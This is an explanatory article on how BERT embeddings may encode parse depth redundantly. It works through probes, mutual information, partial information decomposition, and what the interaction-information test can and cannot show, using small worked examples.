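# Redundant encoding of linguistic information in embeddings, and mutual-information tests for it

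## Embeddings, parse depth, probes and mutual information

A language model encodes information redundantly when it stores the same fact about a text in more than one part of its internal vectors. The fact considered here is how deep a word sits in the tree a linguist would draw to show the sentence's grammar. The model turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, from which researchers can recover this depth fairly accurately. If they can do so from the first half of the vector alone, the question is whether the second half repeats the same information or holds something different.

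In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) studied this question in BERT, a language model from Google. They compared how much information about depth each half carries with how much the whole carries. They wanted to know whether BERT uses its information about syntax. If an experimenter alters one copy of that information while the model relies on another, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

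### Embeddings

An embedding is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. A token is a word or a piece of a word. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and splits rare words into several. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without giving it parse trees. For the main training task, they picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and each token has an embedding of 768 numbers at every layer. A seven-word sentence therefore yields 5,376 numbers per layer if each word is a single token.

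Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* that a model of this family keeps one running vector per token, and every component takes its input from that vector and adds its output back in. Each layer therefore builds on the earlier ones, and an embedding "from layer 4" is the running vector after the fourth round of additions.

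Older systems such as word2vec gave each word one fixed vector. BERT's embeddings depend on the whole sentence, as they must to capture grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) gives the example of "love", which is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". A fixed vector for "love" could not distinguish the two cases.

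A dimension of an embedding is one of its 768 numbered entries. A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, such as the 12th entry plus half of the 400th. A property may vary cleanly along a direction even when no single dimension tracks it well. Splitting the vector between dimensions 384 and 385 can therefore divide a direction, leaving some of its dimensions in each half.

### Dependency trees and parse depth

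A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to its head, the word it modifies or completes. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) require that one word, the root, has no head, that every other word has exactly one, and that a unique path leads from the root to each word. In their example, "United canceled the morning flights to Houston", the verb "canceled" is the root. "United" (who canceled) and "flights" (what they canceled) attach to the verb. "The", "morning" and "Houston" attach to "flights", and "to" attaches to "Houston".

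Parse depth is the number of steps from a word up to the root:

| Word | Head | Parse depth |
|---|---|---|
| United | canceled | 1 |
| canceled | none (root) | 0 |
| the | flights | 2 |
| morning | flights | 2 |
| flights | canceled | 1 |
| to | Houston | 3 |
| Houston | flights | 2 |

Depth has little to do with position in the sentence. The last word here is shallower than the one before it. The same goes for the tree distance between two words, which is the number of links on the path that joins them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the word "store" stands right beside "was" but lies four links away from it in the tree, while "chef", six words back from "was", is one link away. (It was the chef who ran out of food.)

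Depth also depends partly on convention. The tree above treats "Houston" as the head of "to". The older Stanford scheme reverses the two, which would put "to" at depth 2 and "Houston" at depth 3. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) uses Stanford-style trees and calls such choices somewhat arbitrary. So when a study reports information about parse depth, that depth is defined by one annotation scheme and measured on one collection of sentences. Most of the work on BERT uses the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed English whose best-known part comes from the *Wall Street Journal*.

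### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from embeddings while the language model stays fixed. They train it on embeddings paired with the correct values of the property, then test it on sentences it has not seen. If it predicts well, the embeddings must contain information about the property.

Hewitt and Manning designed two probes for trees, and their work is the ancestor of most of what follows. Both consist of a single matrix B with 768 columns, which maps an embedding z to a new and usually shorter vector Bz. The depth probe takes the squared length of that new vector as its prediction:

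predicted depth of word i = ‖B zᵢ‖²

The distance probe does the same with the difference between two words' embeddings:

predicted tree distance between words i and j = ‖B(zᵢ − zⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B by gradient descent to minimize the average absolute error between the predicted and true depths or distances. To turn predicted distances into a tree, the experimenter connects all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total length. Hewitt and Manning deliberately kept the design simple. They grant that a deep network would parse better, but they wanted to show only that one linear map, the same for every sentence, represents the tree in ordinary geometry.

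For the seventh layer of BERT-base, such trees contained 79.8% of the correct links, and the depth probe picked the right root in 88.0% of sentences. By comparison, linking each word to the next one gets 48.9% of the links right. A network with random, untrained weights, running on top of context-free word vectors, gets 59.8% of the links and 64.4% of the roots, so a fair part of the score doesn't depend on what BERT learned about context in training. BERT still scores much higher than this baseline, even though it wasn't trained on parse trees.

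Hewitt and Manning also varied the number of rows of B, and so the length of Bz. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 rows. This plateau does not show that syntax is confined to a small part of the 768-number vector, or that the vector holds no second copy. Each row of B is a direction that may draw on all 768 dimensions, so the result does not locate syntax in particular entries. Training also does not reward the probe for using a second set of 64 directions that would have worked as well as the first, so the probe could miss a redundant copy.

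Later studies found that structural probes recover some syntactic links much better than others. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on BERT-large and on two models of 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Accuracy fell with the distance between the linked words in the sentence and with their depth in the parse tree. For links whose head was at depth 10, the probe did about as well as the raw embeddings with no trained map. Vigneaux and colleagues broke the score down by type of grammatical link in five models, from BERT-base up to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probes recovered links to passive auxiliaries very well and links between clauses badly, even where the two types were about equally common in the corpus. An average score for "syntax" therefore depends heavily on the short, shallow links.

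A probe score cannot show whether the model uses the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the set-up, in which the language model and the probe are trained separately and the model's original task plays no part in training the probe. What a probe detects can differ widely from what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct after breaking the model's activations down into 16,384 learned features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's own True/False answer was most sensitive (chance would give fewer than one).

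### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

If a probe gets 80% accuracy from each half of an embedding and 85% from the whole, it is hard to tell how much information the halves share. Information theory offers quantities that, unlike accuracies, can be meaningfully added and subtracted.

Pick one of the seven words of the airline sentence at random and call its depth D. One word in seven has depth 0, two have depth 1, three have depth 2 and one has depth 3. The entropy of D is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks at anything else:

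H(D) = −Σ p(d) ln p(d) = (1/7) ln 7 + (2/7) ln(7/2) + (3/7) ln(7/3) + (1/7) ln 7 ≈ 1.277 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is computed with the natural logarithm, and equals about 1.44 bits. If the four depths had been equally common, the entropy would have been ln 4, or about 1.386 nats, which is the maximum for four values.

Mutual information is the average reduction in that uncertainty from knowing an embedding Z:

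I(Z;D) = H(D) − H(D|Z)

Here H(D|Z) is the average uncertainty about D that remains once Z is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when Z and D are independent, so unlike a correlation coefficient, it detects any form of dependence.

A toy embedding has two parts. The first, Z1, encodes only whether a word is shallow (depth 0 or 1) or deep (depth 2 or 3). The three shallow words have depths 0, 1 and 1, which leaves 0.637 nats of uncertainty about depth. The four deep words have depths 2, 2, 2 and 3, which leaves 0.562 nats. The weighted average is 0.594 nats, so I(Z1;D) = 1.277 − 0.594 = 0.683 nats.

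For the second part, Z2, consider two designs. It might be an exact copy of Z1. Or it might show whether the depth is odd or even, which by the same arithmetic is also worth 0.683 nats on its own. Measured one at a time, the parts look identical under both designs. To separate them takes conditional mutual information, the further reduction in uncertainty that Z2 brings to someone who already knows Z1:

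I(Z2;D|Z1) = H(D|Z1) − H(D|Z1,Z2)

The copy adds no further information. The odd-or-even version removes all of the remaining 0.594 nats of uncertainty about depth, since a shallow word of even depth must have depth 0, a deep word of odd depth must have depth 3, and so on.

| Information about D, in nats | Z2 copies Z1 | Z2 shows odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Z1 alone | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Z2 alone | 0.683 | 0.683 |
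| Z2, once Z1 is known | 0 | 0.594 |
| Z1 and Z2 together | 0.683 | 1.277 |

(The second design adds 0.594 and not the full 0.683 because Z1 already gives a hint about odd and even. Three of the four deep words have an even depth, and only one of the three shallow words does.)

The bottom row is the sum of the first and third, and this holds in general. The chain rule for mutual information states that

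I(Z;D) = I(Z1;D) + I(Z2;D|Z1)

whenever Z1 and Z2 together make up Z. The opening question now has an exact form. The second half repeats the first to the extent that it is informative on its own and stops being informative once the first half is known.

Researchers can't do this sum by counting with real embeddings, because a vector of 768 finely graded numbers almost never occurs twice. They have to estimate the information with a trained model, such as a probe. Pimentel and colleagues show how to do this with a probe that assigns a probability to every possible value of the property, unlike Hewitt and Manning's depth probe, which gives a single number. The probe's cross-entropy is the average, over many words, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct value. The cross-entropy is never smaller than the true H(D|Z), so H(D) minus the cross-entropy is never larger than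 the true mutual information. On the airline sentence, a probe with a cross-entropy of 0.8 nats would show that the embedding holds at least 0.477 nats of information about depth. A better probe would bring this lower bound closer to the true value.

Two facts about these quantities will do a good deal of work later. One is a ceiling. Depth takes separate whole-number values, so the uncertainty that remains about it cannot fall below zero, and therefore

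I(Z;D) ≤ H(D)

An embedding of any length can carry at most 1.277 nats of information about parse depth in the airline sentence. This limit depends on the sentences and the annotation scheme, not on the language model. A larger corpus with more varied depths has a higher limit.

The other is that a part never carries more than the whole:

I(Z1;D) ≤ I(Z;D)

This follows from the chain rule, because conditional mutual information is never negative. It is also a case of the data-processing inequality, on which Pimentel and colleagues base their account. Under this inequality, applying a function to a representation can lose information about a property but cannot create it, and discarding 384 of 768 numbers is such a function.

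Both inequalities hold for the true quantities, but estimates can violate them. Researchers usually train separate networks to measure a half and the whole, and the two networks may fall short of the true values by different amounts. Pimentel and colleagues had this problem with their own measure, the information in an embedding minus the information in a processed version of it. The true difference cannot be negative, but the estimate can be, and they offered no remedy.

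## What it means to encode a property redundantly

In the toy embedding above, the second part either copied the first or separated odd depths from even ones. Real embeddings can fall anywhere between these designs, and researchers call them redundant for several reasons. Two parts may hold the same numbers (exact copy). Either part alone may give all the available information about depth (sufficiency). The parts may share some of that information (overlap). The model may still work when one part is removed (functional backup). Evidence for one of these kinds of redundancy often doesn't support the others.

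### The four conditions

Tucker and colleagues introduce their problem by imagining a model whose embedding consists of one vector, representing the sentence's dependency structure, written out twice. The two halves, Z1 and Z2, are equal, so any information in one, including information about depth, is also in the other.

Sufficiency concerns the property alone. Each part carries all the information about depth that the whole carries:

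I(Z1;D) = I(Z2;D) = I(Z;D)

By the chain rule, this means that I(Z2;D|Z1) and I(Z1;D|Z2) are both zero. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, use the same condition for two pictures of one object and call it mutual redundancy. They also define a one-way version, in which one picture is redundant if it adds nothing about the label beyond what the other gives. The one-way version is much weaker, because a Z2 made of pure noise satisfies it despite having no information about D. The two-way version also holds trivially when the halves carry no information about depth, so sufficiency amounts to redundant encoding only if I(Z;D) is above zero.

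Overlap is closest to the ordinary meaning of redundant encoding, and to what Tucker and colleagues infer from their test, namely "shared syntactic information" between the halves. It is also the hardest to define. The usual framework is partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, set it out for the problem of choosing input variables. It divides the information about D into four amounts, none of them negative:

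I(Z1;D) = unique₁ + shared

I(Z2;D) = unique₂ + shared

I(Z;D) = unique₁ + unique₂ + shared + synergy

Synergy is information about D that is available only from both parts together. The framework has three equations but four unknowns, so ordinary mutual information alone can't determine the shared amount. It needs one more definition, and theorists have proposed several that differ in detail. Wollstadt and colleagues use one by Bertschinger and others, which assumes that unique information should depend only on how each part relates to D by itself. Unique₁ is then the lowest value of I(Z1;D|Z2) across all joint distributions that preserve the relation between Z1 and D and the relation between Z2 and D.

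For the airline sentence, Z1 shows whether the depth is shallow or deep, and Z2 shows whether it is odd or even. Depth determines both parts, so only one joint distribution qualifies. Each part has 0.594 nats of unique information, and there is no synergy. The two parts share 0.683 − 0.594 = 0.089 nats, a small overlap even though they looked purely complementary.

Functional backup depends on how the rest of the model uses the embedding. Two parts of an embedding back each other up if the model's output is preserved when either one is removed but not when both are. To test this, an experimenter overwrites one or both parts with zeros or some other fixed value, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with the original. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes this technique, called ablation, as a way to find the dimensions that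 matter to the model's predictions.

### Which condition implies which

An exact copy implies sufficiency, because the second half adds no information to an identical first half. Sufficiency in turn implies overlap. If Z1 alone carries all of I(Z;D), then unique₂ and synergy are both zero. If Z2 alone also carries all of it, unique₁ is zero too, so all of I(Z;D) is shared. The reverse implications do not hold.

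| Implication | Does it hold? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy → sufficiency | Yes | An identical half adds nothing |
| Sufficiency → exact copy | No | One half stores depth and word length, the other stores depth times minus ten and part of speech |
| Sufficiency → overlap | Yes, if I(Z;D) > 0 | All the information is shared |
| Overlap → sufficiency | No | Shallow-or-deep and odd-or-even share 0.089 nats, but each lacks 0.594 |
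| Exact copy → functional backup | No | Later layers read only one copy, or add the two together, so that losing one halves the sum |
| Functional backup → overlap | Not in general | The output has nothing to do with depth, or later layers get depth from other tokens |

The implication in the last row does hold in a special case. If the later layers use only this one embedding, and the output stays exactly the same when either half is removed, then the output can be computed from Z1 alone and also from Z2 alone. Any information about depth in the output must therefore be in both halves, so they overlap by at least that much. Real experiments rarely meet these conditions. BERT's later layers read the embeddings of every token in the sentence. Experimenters also often compare only average accuracy on a task before and after the removal, and that average can stay the same while individual outputs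 change.

### A test case: noisy copies of one bit

A repetition code is a good test of these definitions because most people would readily call it redundant. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* uses one to make an unreliable disk drive more reliable by writing every bit three times. Suppose that three dimensions of an embedding each record whether a word is shallow or deep, that the two are equally common, and that each dimension is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others.

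A decoder that reads one dimension has an error rate of 10%. With three dimensions, the best rule is a majority vote, which fails when two or all three are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

So the error rate falls to 2.8%. The information rises as well:

| Noisy copies read | Error rate | Information about the bit, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.368 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.514 |
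| 3 | 2.8% | 0.598 |

(A second copy doesn't reduce the error rate, because when the two disagree the decoder can only guess. It does show the decoder which cases are doubtful, and mutual information registers this where accuracy does not.)

Any two of these copies disagree 18% of the time, so they are not exact duplicates. One copy provides 0.368 nats of information about the bit, while two provide 0.514, so neither is sufficient alone. On Bertschinger's definition, they still overlap completely. The definition considers only how each copy relates to the bit, and both relate to it in the same way. One of the permitted joint distributions therefore makes the copies identical, which reduces the unique information to zero. All 0.368 nats count as shared, and the 0.146 nats gained from reading a second copy count as synergy. This gain comes from averaging, but it has the same name as the gain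 from combining a cipher with its key because both are available only to someone who has both parts.

Copies can provide full or partial functional backup. If the copies were perfect, losing any one would not change the majority vote. With noisy copies, overwriting one dimension with a fixed value changes the vote in 9% of cases and raises the error rate back to 10%.

Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, take the strict view of such cases. In their example, two measurements each have an average of −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the measurements keeps the classes equally far apart and divides the noise by √2, which cuts the error rate from about 16% to 8%. They conclude that variables of this kind "are not truly redundant", and reserve the term for perfectly correlated variables,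 where the second adds no information. Their conclusion holds if redundancy means sufficiency, but if it means overlap, the same two variables are highly redundant.

### Distributed codes, irrelevant dimensions and correlation

Sometimes a property is encoded across several dimensions and can be read only from all of them together. Let Z1 be a coin flip, and let Z2 repeat the flip for shallow words and reverse it for deep ones. Neither Z1 nor Z2 alone carries any information about depth, but comparing them shows whether the word is shallow or deep, so the encoding is purely synergistic, with no redundancy. Guyon and Elisseeff draw the same situation as four clusters of points at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, so that neither axis alone separates the classes.

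Two variables can also have both redundancy and synergy. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an example in which both variables contain one bit of the target. A second bit is scrambled in one variable and the key is in the other, so recovering that bit requires both. The pair therefore has one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy.

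A distributed code may therefore be redundant or not. One part of a redundant code may also hold its copy of the property in distributed form. The (7,4) Hamming code, MacKay's next example after the repetition code, adds three check bits to four message bits. One check bit records whether the sum of the first three message bits is odd or even. The first message bit can therefore be read directly or computed from the second and third message bits and that check bit, though none of these three carries any information about it alone. If Z1 is the first bit and Z2 is the other three, each part is sufficient, but a search for single dimensions that duplicate one another would not find this redundancy.

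Dropping an irrelevant dimension loses no information about depth, just as dropping a spare copy loses none, but an irrelevant dimension can't serve as a second source. If dropping Z2 loses no information about depth, then unique₂ and synergy are both zero, and any information Z2 carries about depth must be shared. To tell the two cases apart, one can train a probe on Z2 alone. It would do well if Z2 holds a copy, and no better than guessing if Z2 is irrelevant.

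Correlation between dimensions is a poor guide. Two dimensions may rise and fall together because both track whether a word begins with a capital letter, which has little to do with its depth. Correlation can mislead even when the dimensions do bear on the property:

- Let Z2 be random noise with a standard deviation of 10, and let Z1 be the same noise plus 1 for deep words and minus 1 for shallow ones. Their correlation is 0.995. Yet Z2 alone carries no information about depth and Z1 alone carries almost none, while subtracting one from the other gives the answer exactly.
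- Let Z1 be plus 1 for deep words and minus 1 for shallow ones, and let Z2 have size 1 for deep words and 2 for shallow ones, with a random sign. Their correlation is zero, and each is sufficient.

### Task-specific and diffused redundancy

*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) examines all 9,984 dimensions of BERT-base's layers and input embeddings. Under its definition of general redundancy, two dimensions are redundant if their values are strongly correlated over a corpus, positively or negatively, regardless of what property they encode.

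Dalvi and colleagues define task-specific redundancy relative to a property such as part of speech, and they define it differently for layers and for dimensions. A layer is redundant if a linear classifier trained on it alone keeps at least 99% of the performance of one trained on all the layers together. This is sufficiency with some tolerance, and they point out that two such layers need not be identical or represent the property in the same way. For dimensions, they look for a minimal set on which a classifier performs about as well as on the full set. They count all the other dimensions as redundant, and state that these include irrelevant dimensions as well as duplicated ones. This is the one-way condition of Federici and colleagues, which pure noise can meet, so a model can have many redundant dimensions in this sense without holding a second copy of anything.

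Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, study image models and choose the dimensions of a single layer at random. A layer has diffused redundancy if many random subsets above a certain size perform about as well as the whole layer on a variety of tasks. "Redundancy" here means that a part can do the work of the whole, and "diffused" means that it hardly matters which part. Their measure depends on a tolerance δ chosen by the analyst:

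DR = 1 − f/n

where n is the number of dimensions in the layer and f is the smallest subset size at which random subsets reach, on average, a fraction δ of the full layer's performance. If 200 random dimensions out of 1,000 are enough, DR is 0.8. A value above 0.5 bears directly on split embeddings, because a subset of that size fits into the layer twice. One could cut the layer in half at random and expect each half, on average, to perform nearly as well as the whole.

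The two definitions can disagree sharply. Take a layer of 1,000 dimensions and a yes-or-no property for which both answers are equally common. If every dimension encodes the answer, the minimal set has one member, and Dalvi and colleagues would count the other 999 as redundant. They would also count 999 if one dimension encoded the answer and the rest were noise. With δ at 0.9, however, DR is 0.999 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, where a random subset must include 800 dimensions before its average accuracy, counting correct guesses, reaches 90%.

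Neither definition covers functional backup. In both studies, the experimenters train a new linear classifier for each subset, so the classifier can adapt to the dimensions that remain. The model's later layers are not retrained, so they cannot adapt when someone removes half of an embedding.

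## The mutual-information test and what it measures

By the chain rule, the second half of an embedding repeats the first to the extent that it stops being informative once someone knows the first. Tucker and colleagues check for this without estimating a conditional quantity. They estimate three ordinary mutual informations and infer that the halves share information about parse depth if

I(Z1;D) + I(Z2;D) > I(Z;D)

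They offer this as an intuition and don't derive it. The intuition is the one that applies to rugs. If two rugs of 6 square metres each cover only 9 square metres of floor, they must overlap by 3. The redundancy score is the corresponding difference for information:

R = I(Z1;D) + I(Z2;D) − I(Z;D)

In the toy embedding for the airline sentence, R is 0.683 nats if the second part, Z2, copies the first, Z1. If Z2 instead encodes whether the depth is odd or even, R is 0.683 + 0.683 − 1.277 = 0.089 nats. The test is positive for both designs, even though in the second design, Z2 supplies everything about depth that Z1 lacks, so the size of R matters as well as its sign.

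The comparison with rugs is also flawed, because two halves of an embedding can carry more information together than the sum of what each carries alone, whereas two rugs can never cover more floor than the sum of their areas. This causes most of the difficulties with the test.

### Deriving the score and its limits

Substituting the chain rule, I(Z;D) = I(Z1;D) + I(Z2;D|Z1), into the definition gives

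R = I(Z2;D) − I(Z2;D|Z1)

This is the drop in the second half's value to someone who learns the first half. A further step gives a form that compares the halves directly. The chain rule also applies to the information that Z2 carries about the pair (Z1, D), and one can take the members of the pair in either order:

I(Z2;Z1,D) = I(Z1;Z2) + I(Z2;D|Z1)

I(Z2;Z1,D) = I(Z2;D) + I(Z1;Z2|D)

The right-hand sides must be equal. Rearranging them gives I(Z2;D) − I(Z2;D|Z1) = I(Z1;Z2) − I(Z1;Z2|D), and therefore

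R = I(Z1;Z2) − I(Z1;Z2|D)

The first term is the total dependence between the halves. The second is the dependence that remains among words of the same depth. R is the difference, so it leaves out duplication that has nothing to do with depth. If both halves also record an unrelated fact, such as whether a word begins with a capital letter, this adds the same amount to both terms and cancels. (When the halves are exact copies made of continuous numbers, both terms are infinite and this form is useless. The original definition still works, because information about depth cannot exceed H(D).)

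The upper limit on R follows from the first of these two forms. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so R cannot exceed I(Z2;D). Exchanging the halves shows that it cannot exceed I(Z1;D) either:

R ≤ min{ I(Z1;D), I(Z2;D) }

R equals I(Z2;D) exactly when the second half adds no information about D to what the first provides. If R equals both I(Z1;D) and I(Z2;D), each half is sufficient in the sense defined earlier. A score slightly above zero is evidence of only a small overlap, and Tucker and colleagues claim only "at least some redundancy" from a positive result.

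There is also a lower limit, which comes from the ceiling of H(D) on I(Z;D):

R ≥ I(Z1;D) + I(Z2;D) − H(D)

If the two halves' separate contributions add up to more than the entropy of depth, H(D), then R must be positive, whatever the halves contain. This happens in the odd-or-even design, where the contributions add up to 1.366 nats, H(D) is 1.277 nats, and R equals the difference, 0.089 nats.

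### Interaction information and its use in neuroscience

The score is much older than language models. McGill (1954), in *Multivariate information transmission*, used information theory to measure association in tables with several dimensions. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, write the quantity he introduced, interaction information, as

I(Z1;D|Z2) − I(Z1;D)

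which is −R. According to *Information of Interactions in Complex Systems*, several authors have since reinvented McGill's measure under a variety of names. One of these is co-information, which usually has the same sign as R. Chicharro and Panzeri (2016), in *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain*, explain that researchers traditionally took a positive value as a sign of redundancy and a negative one as a sign of synergy, and treated the two as mutually exclusive. Readers of this literature need to check the sign convention in each paper, since a positive interaction information usually means synergy.

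R is symmetric in its three variables, so swapping Z1 and D does not change it. The formula therefore does not distinguish the property, depth, from the halves that encode it.

Neuroscientists adopted the measure to test whether brain cells duplicate one another's signals or work in combination. Gat and Tishby (1999), in *Synergy and redundancy among brain cells of behaving monkeys*, defined synergy as the information two cells provide together minus the sum of what each provides alone, which is again −R. Others call it the redundancy-synergy index, and Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, call it "WholeMinusSum" synergy.

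In Gat and Tishby's experiment, monkeys had to remember the location of a visual stimulus for up to 32 seconds and then touch it. The task alternated between two modes, "Go" and "No-Go", and the experimenters tried to detect the mode from the firing of cells in the frontal cortex. One pair of cells carried 0.139 and 0.082 nats of information about the mode separately but 0.344 nats together, so R was −0.123. In 18 of 19 recording sessions, at least one group of cells showed significant synergy. The experimenters also recorded from the striatum, a deeper region, and tried to tell the period before a reward from the period after it. None of those nine sessions showed synergy, and most values were close to zero.

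Gat and Tishby warn that their method computes only lower bounds on information, and that this can reverse the sign of the result. If the bound is tighter for pairs than for single cells, the data will seem to show synergy that isn't there, and if it is tighter for single cells, they will seem to show redundancy. With embeddings, too, an estimator can underestimate mutual information and still overstate R. Suppose that each half carries 1 nat about depth and the whole carries 2, so that R is zero. An estimator that finds all of the information in each half but only 1.7 nats in the whole will give R = 0.3, a positive result even though there is no redundancy.

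### Redundancy minus synergy

Williams and Beer showed that redundancy and synergy can exist side by side, and that interaction information mixes them up. Substituting the three equations of their partial information decomposition into the definition of R gives

R = (unique₁ + shared) + (unique₂ + shared) − (unique₁ + unique₂ + shared + synergy)

R = shared − synergy

Chicharro and Panzeri explain why. Once the first half is known, the second half's contribution loses the information the two halves share and gains the information available only from both together. R compares the second half's contribution before and after the first half is known, so it measures the net effect of both changes.

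If synergy cannot be negative, the shared amount is at least R. A positive R is therefore sufficient for redundancy. It isn't necessary, because an equal or larger amount of synergy can hide the shared information. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, state the full range, which they credit to Goodwell and Kumar:

max{0, R} ≤ shared ≤ min{ I(Z1;D), I(Z2;D) }

These limits hold for every decomposition without negative amounts, however it defines redundancy. This is a considerable strength of the test, because theorists disagree about how much information two variables share. In any such decomposition, a pair with R = 0.5 shares at least 0.5 nats, and if one half carries more information about depth than the other, at least the difference is unique to that half.

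A zero or negative R supports a much weaker conclusion, because the halves could still share as much information as the weaker half contains. The combination of redundancy and synergy is not rare. Van Santen and colleagues generated 800 random distributions over small sets of values, decomposed them with the measure by Bertschinger and others described above, and found both redundancy and synergy in at least 91% of them.

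They also work out how R behaves for three variables with a joint normal distribution. If one part has a correlation of 0.6 with the target and the other has a correlation of 0.4, R is positive only when the correlation between the two parts is between about 0.14 and 0.90. Above 0.90, the parts fail the test even though they are strongly correlated, because the small difference between them becomes highly informative, as in the earlier example of two dimensions that contain the same noise.

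### Four cases with fair bits

Four small examples, all used by Griffith and Koch to compare measures of synergy, show what R can and cannot distinguish. Each example consists of fair bits, which are independent coin flips with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, each. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match.

- **Copy.** The property D is one bit, and both halves contain it.
- **Separate bits.** D consists of two bits, A and B. The first half contains A and the second contains B.
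- **Cipher.** Each half is an independent random bit, and D is the XOR of the two.
- **Copy plus cipher.** D again consists of A and B. The first half contains A and a random bit X. The second contains A and the XOR of X and B.

| Case | I(Z1;D) | I(Z2;D) | I(Z;D) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Separate bits | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Cipher | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
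| Copy plus cipher | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 |

R gives the expected answer for the copy, where it reaches its upper limit, and for the cipher, where neither half is useful without the other. It fails in the last case, the mixture described earlier of a shared bit A and a scrambled bit B, with X as the key and X XOR B as the ciphertext. The 0.69 nats of redundancy about A and the 0.69 nats of synergy about B cancel out, so R is zero and the test misses that A is perfectly duplicated.

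The rows for separate bits and for copy plus cipher are identical, so no formula that uses only these three mutual informations can tell the cases apart. The dependence between the halves, however, differs. With separate bits, I(Z1;Z2) and I(Z1;Z2|D) are both zero. With copy plus cipher, I(Z1;Z2) is 0.69 because the halves share A, and I(Z1;Z2|D) is also 0.69 because B and the key together determine the ciphertext.

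Van Santen and colleagues separate the two cases by replacing the actual distribution with the highest-entropy distribution that preserves the relation between each pair of the three variables. This removes the cipher, which depends on all three at once, but keeps the shared bit. R then becomes 0.69 for copy plus cipher and stays at zero for separate bits. But the method needs the full joint distribution, which nobody can tabulate for two halves of 384 numbers each.

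An experimenter can sometimes test part of the property instead. Each of the three mutual informations obeys the chain rule in D, so R does too, and R for A and B together equals R for A plus R for B once A is known. For copy plus cipher, the sum is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, and testing A alone would reveal the duplicate. Similarly, an experimenter who found R near zero for parse depth could repeat the test for a coarser property, such as whether a word is shallow or deep.

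### Why measures of redundancy disagree

In the case of separate bits, the halves are independent, each supplies one bit of the property, and R is zero. It is zero whenever redundancy and synergy are equal, and theorists disagree about whether both are zero here.

For parse depth, the case is the odd-or-even design with depths 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally common, which makes the two parts independent.

Williams and Beer's original measure of redundancy works one depth at a time. For each depth d, it takes the average amount by which a half reduces the surprise of finding that depth:

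I(D=d;Z1) = Σ p(z₁|d) [ln 1/p(d) − ln 1/p(d|z₁)]

It then takes the smaller of the values for the two halves and averages the result over all depths:

shared = Σ p(d) min{ I(D=d;Z1), I(D=d;Z2) }

Without the embedding, each depth has a probability of 1/4. Knowing either half of the embedding raises the probability of the true depth to 1/2, which reduces the surprise by ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The reduction is the same for every depth and both halves, so the measure gives 0.69 nats of redundancy. This leaves no unique information in either half, so the remaining 0.69 nats of the whole embedding's information must be synergy.

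Many theorists rejected this result. Griffith and Koch, who draw the example as a circuit in which the two wires never touch, call it "palpably strange". *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the original measure does not fully capture redundancy, because the two halves provide the same amount of information but not the same information. The paper proposes another measure, based on geometry, and an identity property: if the target is the two sources written side by side, their redundancy must equal the mutual information between them. That is zero in this case, and Bertschinger's measure also gives zero.

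The original answer has some merit, though. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, point out that the objection relies on seeing the target as a pair of bits. One could equally call its four values A, B, C and D, and information measures do not normally depend on labels. Parse depth is in fact a single number. For a word at depth 2, "deep" rules out depths 0 and 1, while "even" rules out depths 1 and 3. Both halves rule out depth 1, and some theorists regard this as shared information.

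Liardi and colleagues use two independent bits to show how far the disagreement goes. Here, the bits are whether a depth from 0 to 3 is shallow or deep and whether it is odd or even. Suppose someone first learns whether the depth is at an extreme (0 or 3) or in the middle (1 or 2). Neither bit alone gives any information about this, but once it is known, the two bits carry the same information. For an extreme depth, "shallow" and "even" both mean 0, while "deep" and "odd" both mean 3. Decomposing the depth in this order gives 0.69 nats of redundancy, while decomposing it into shallow-or-deep and then odd-or-even gives none.

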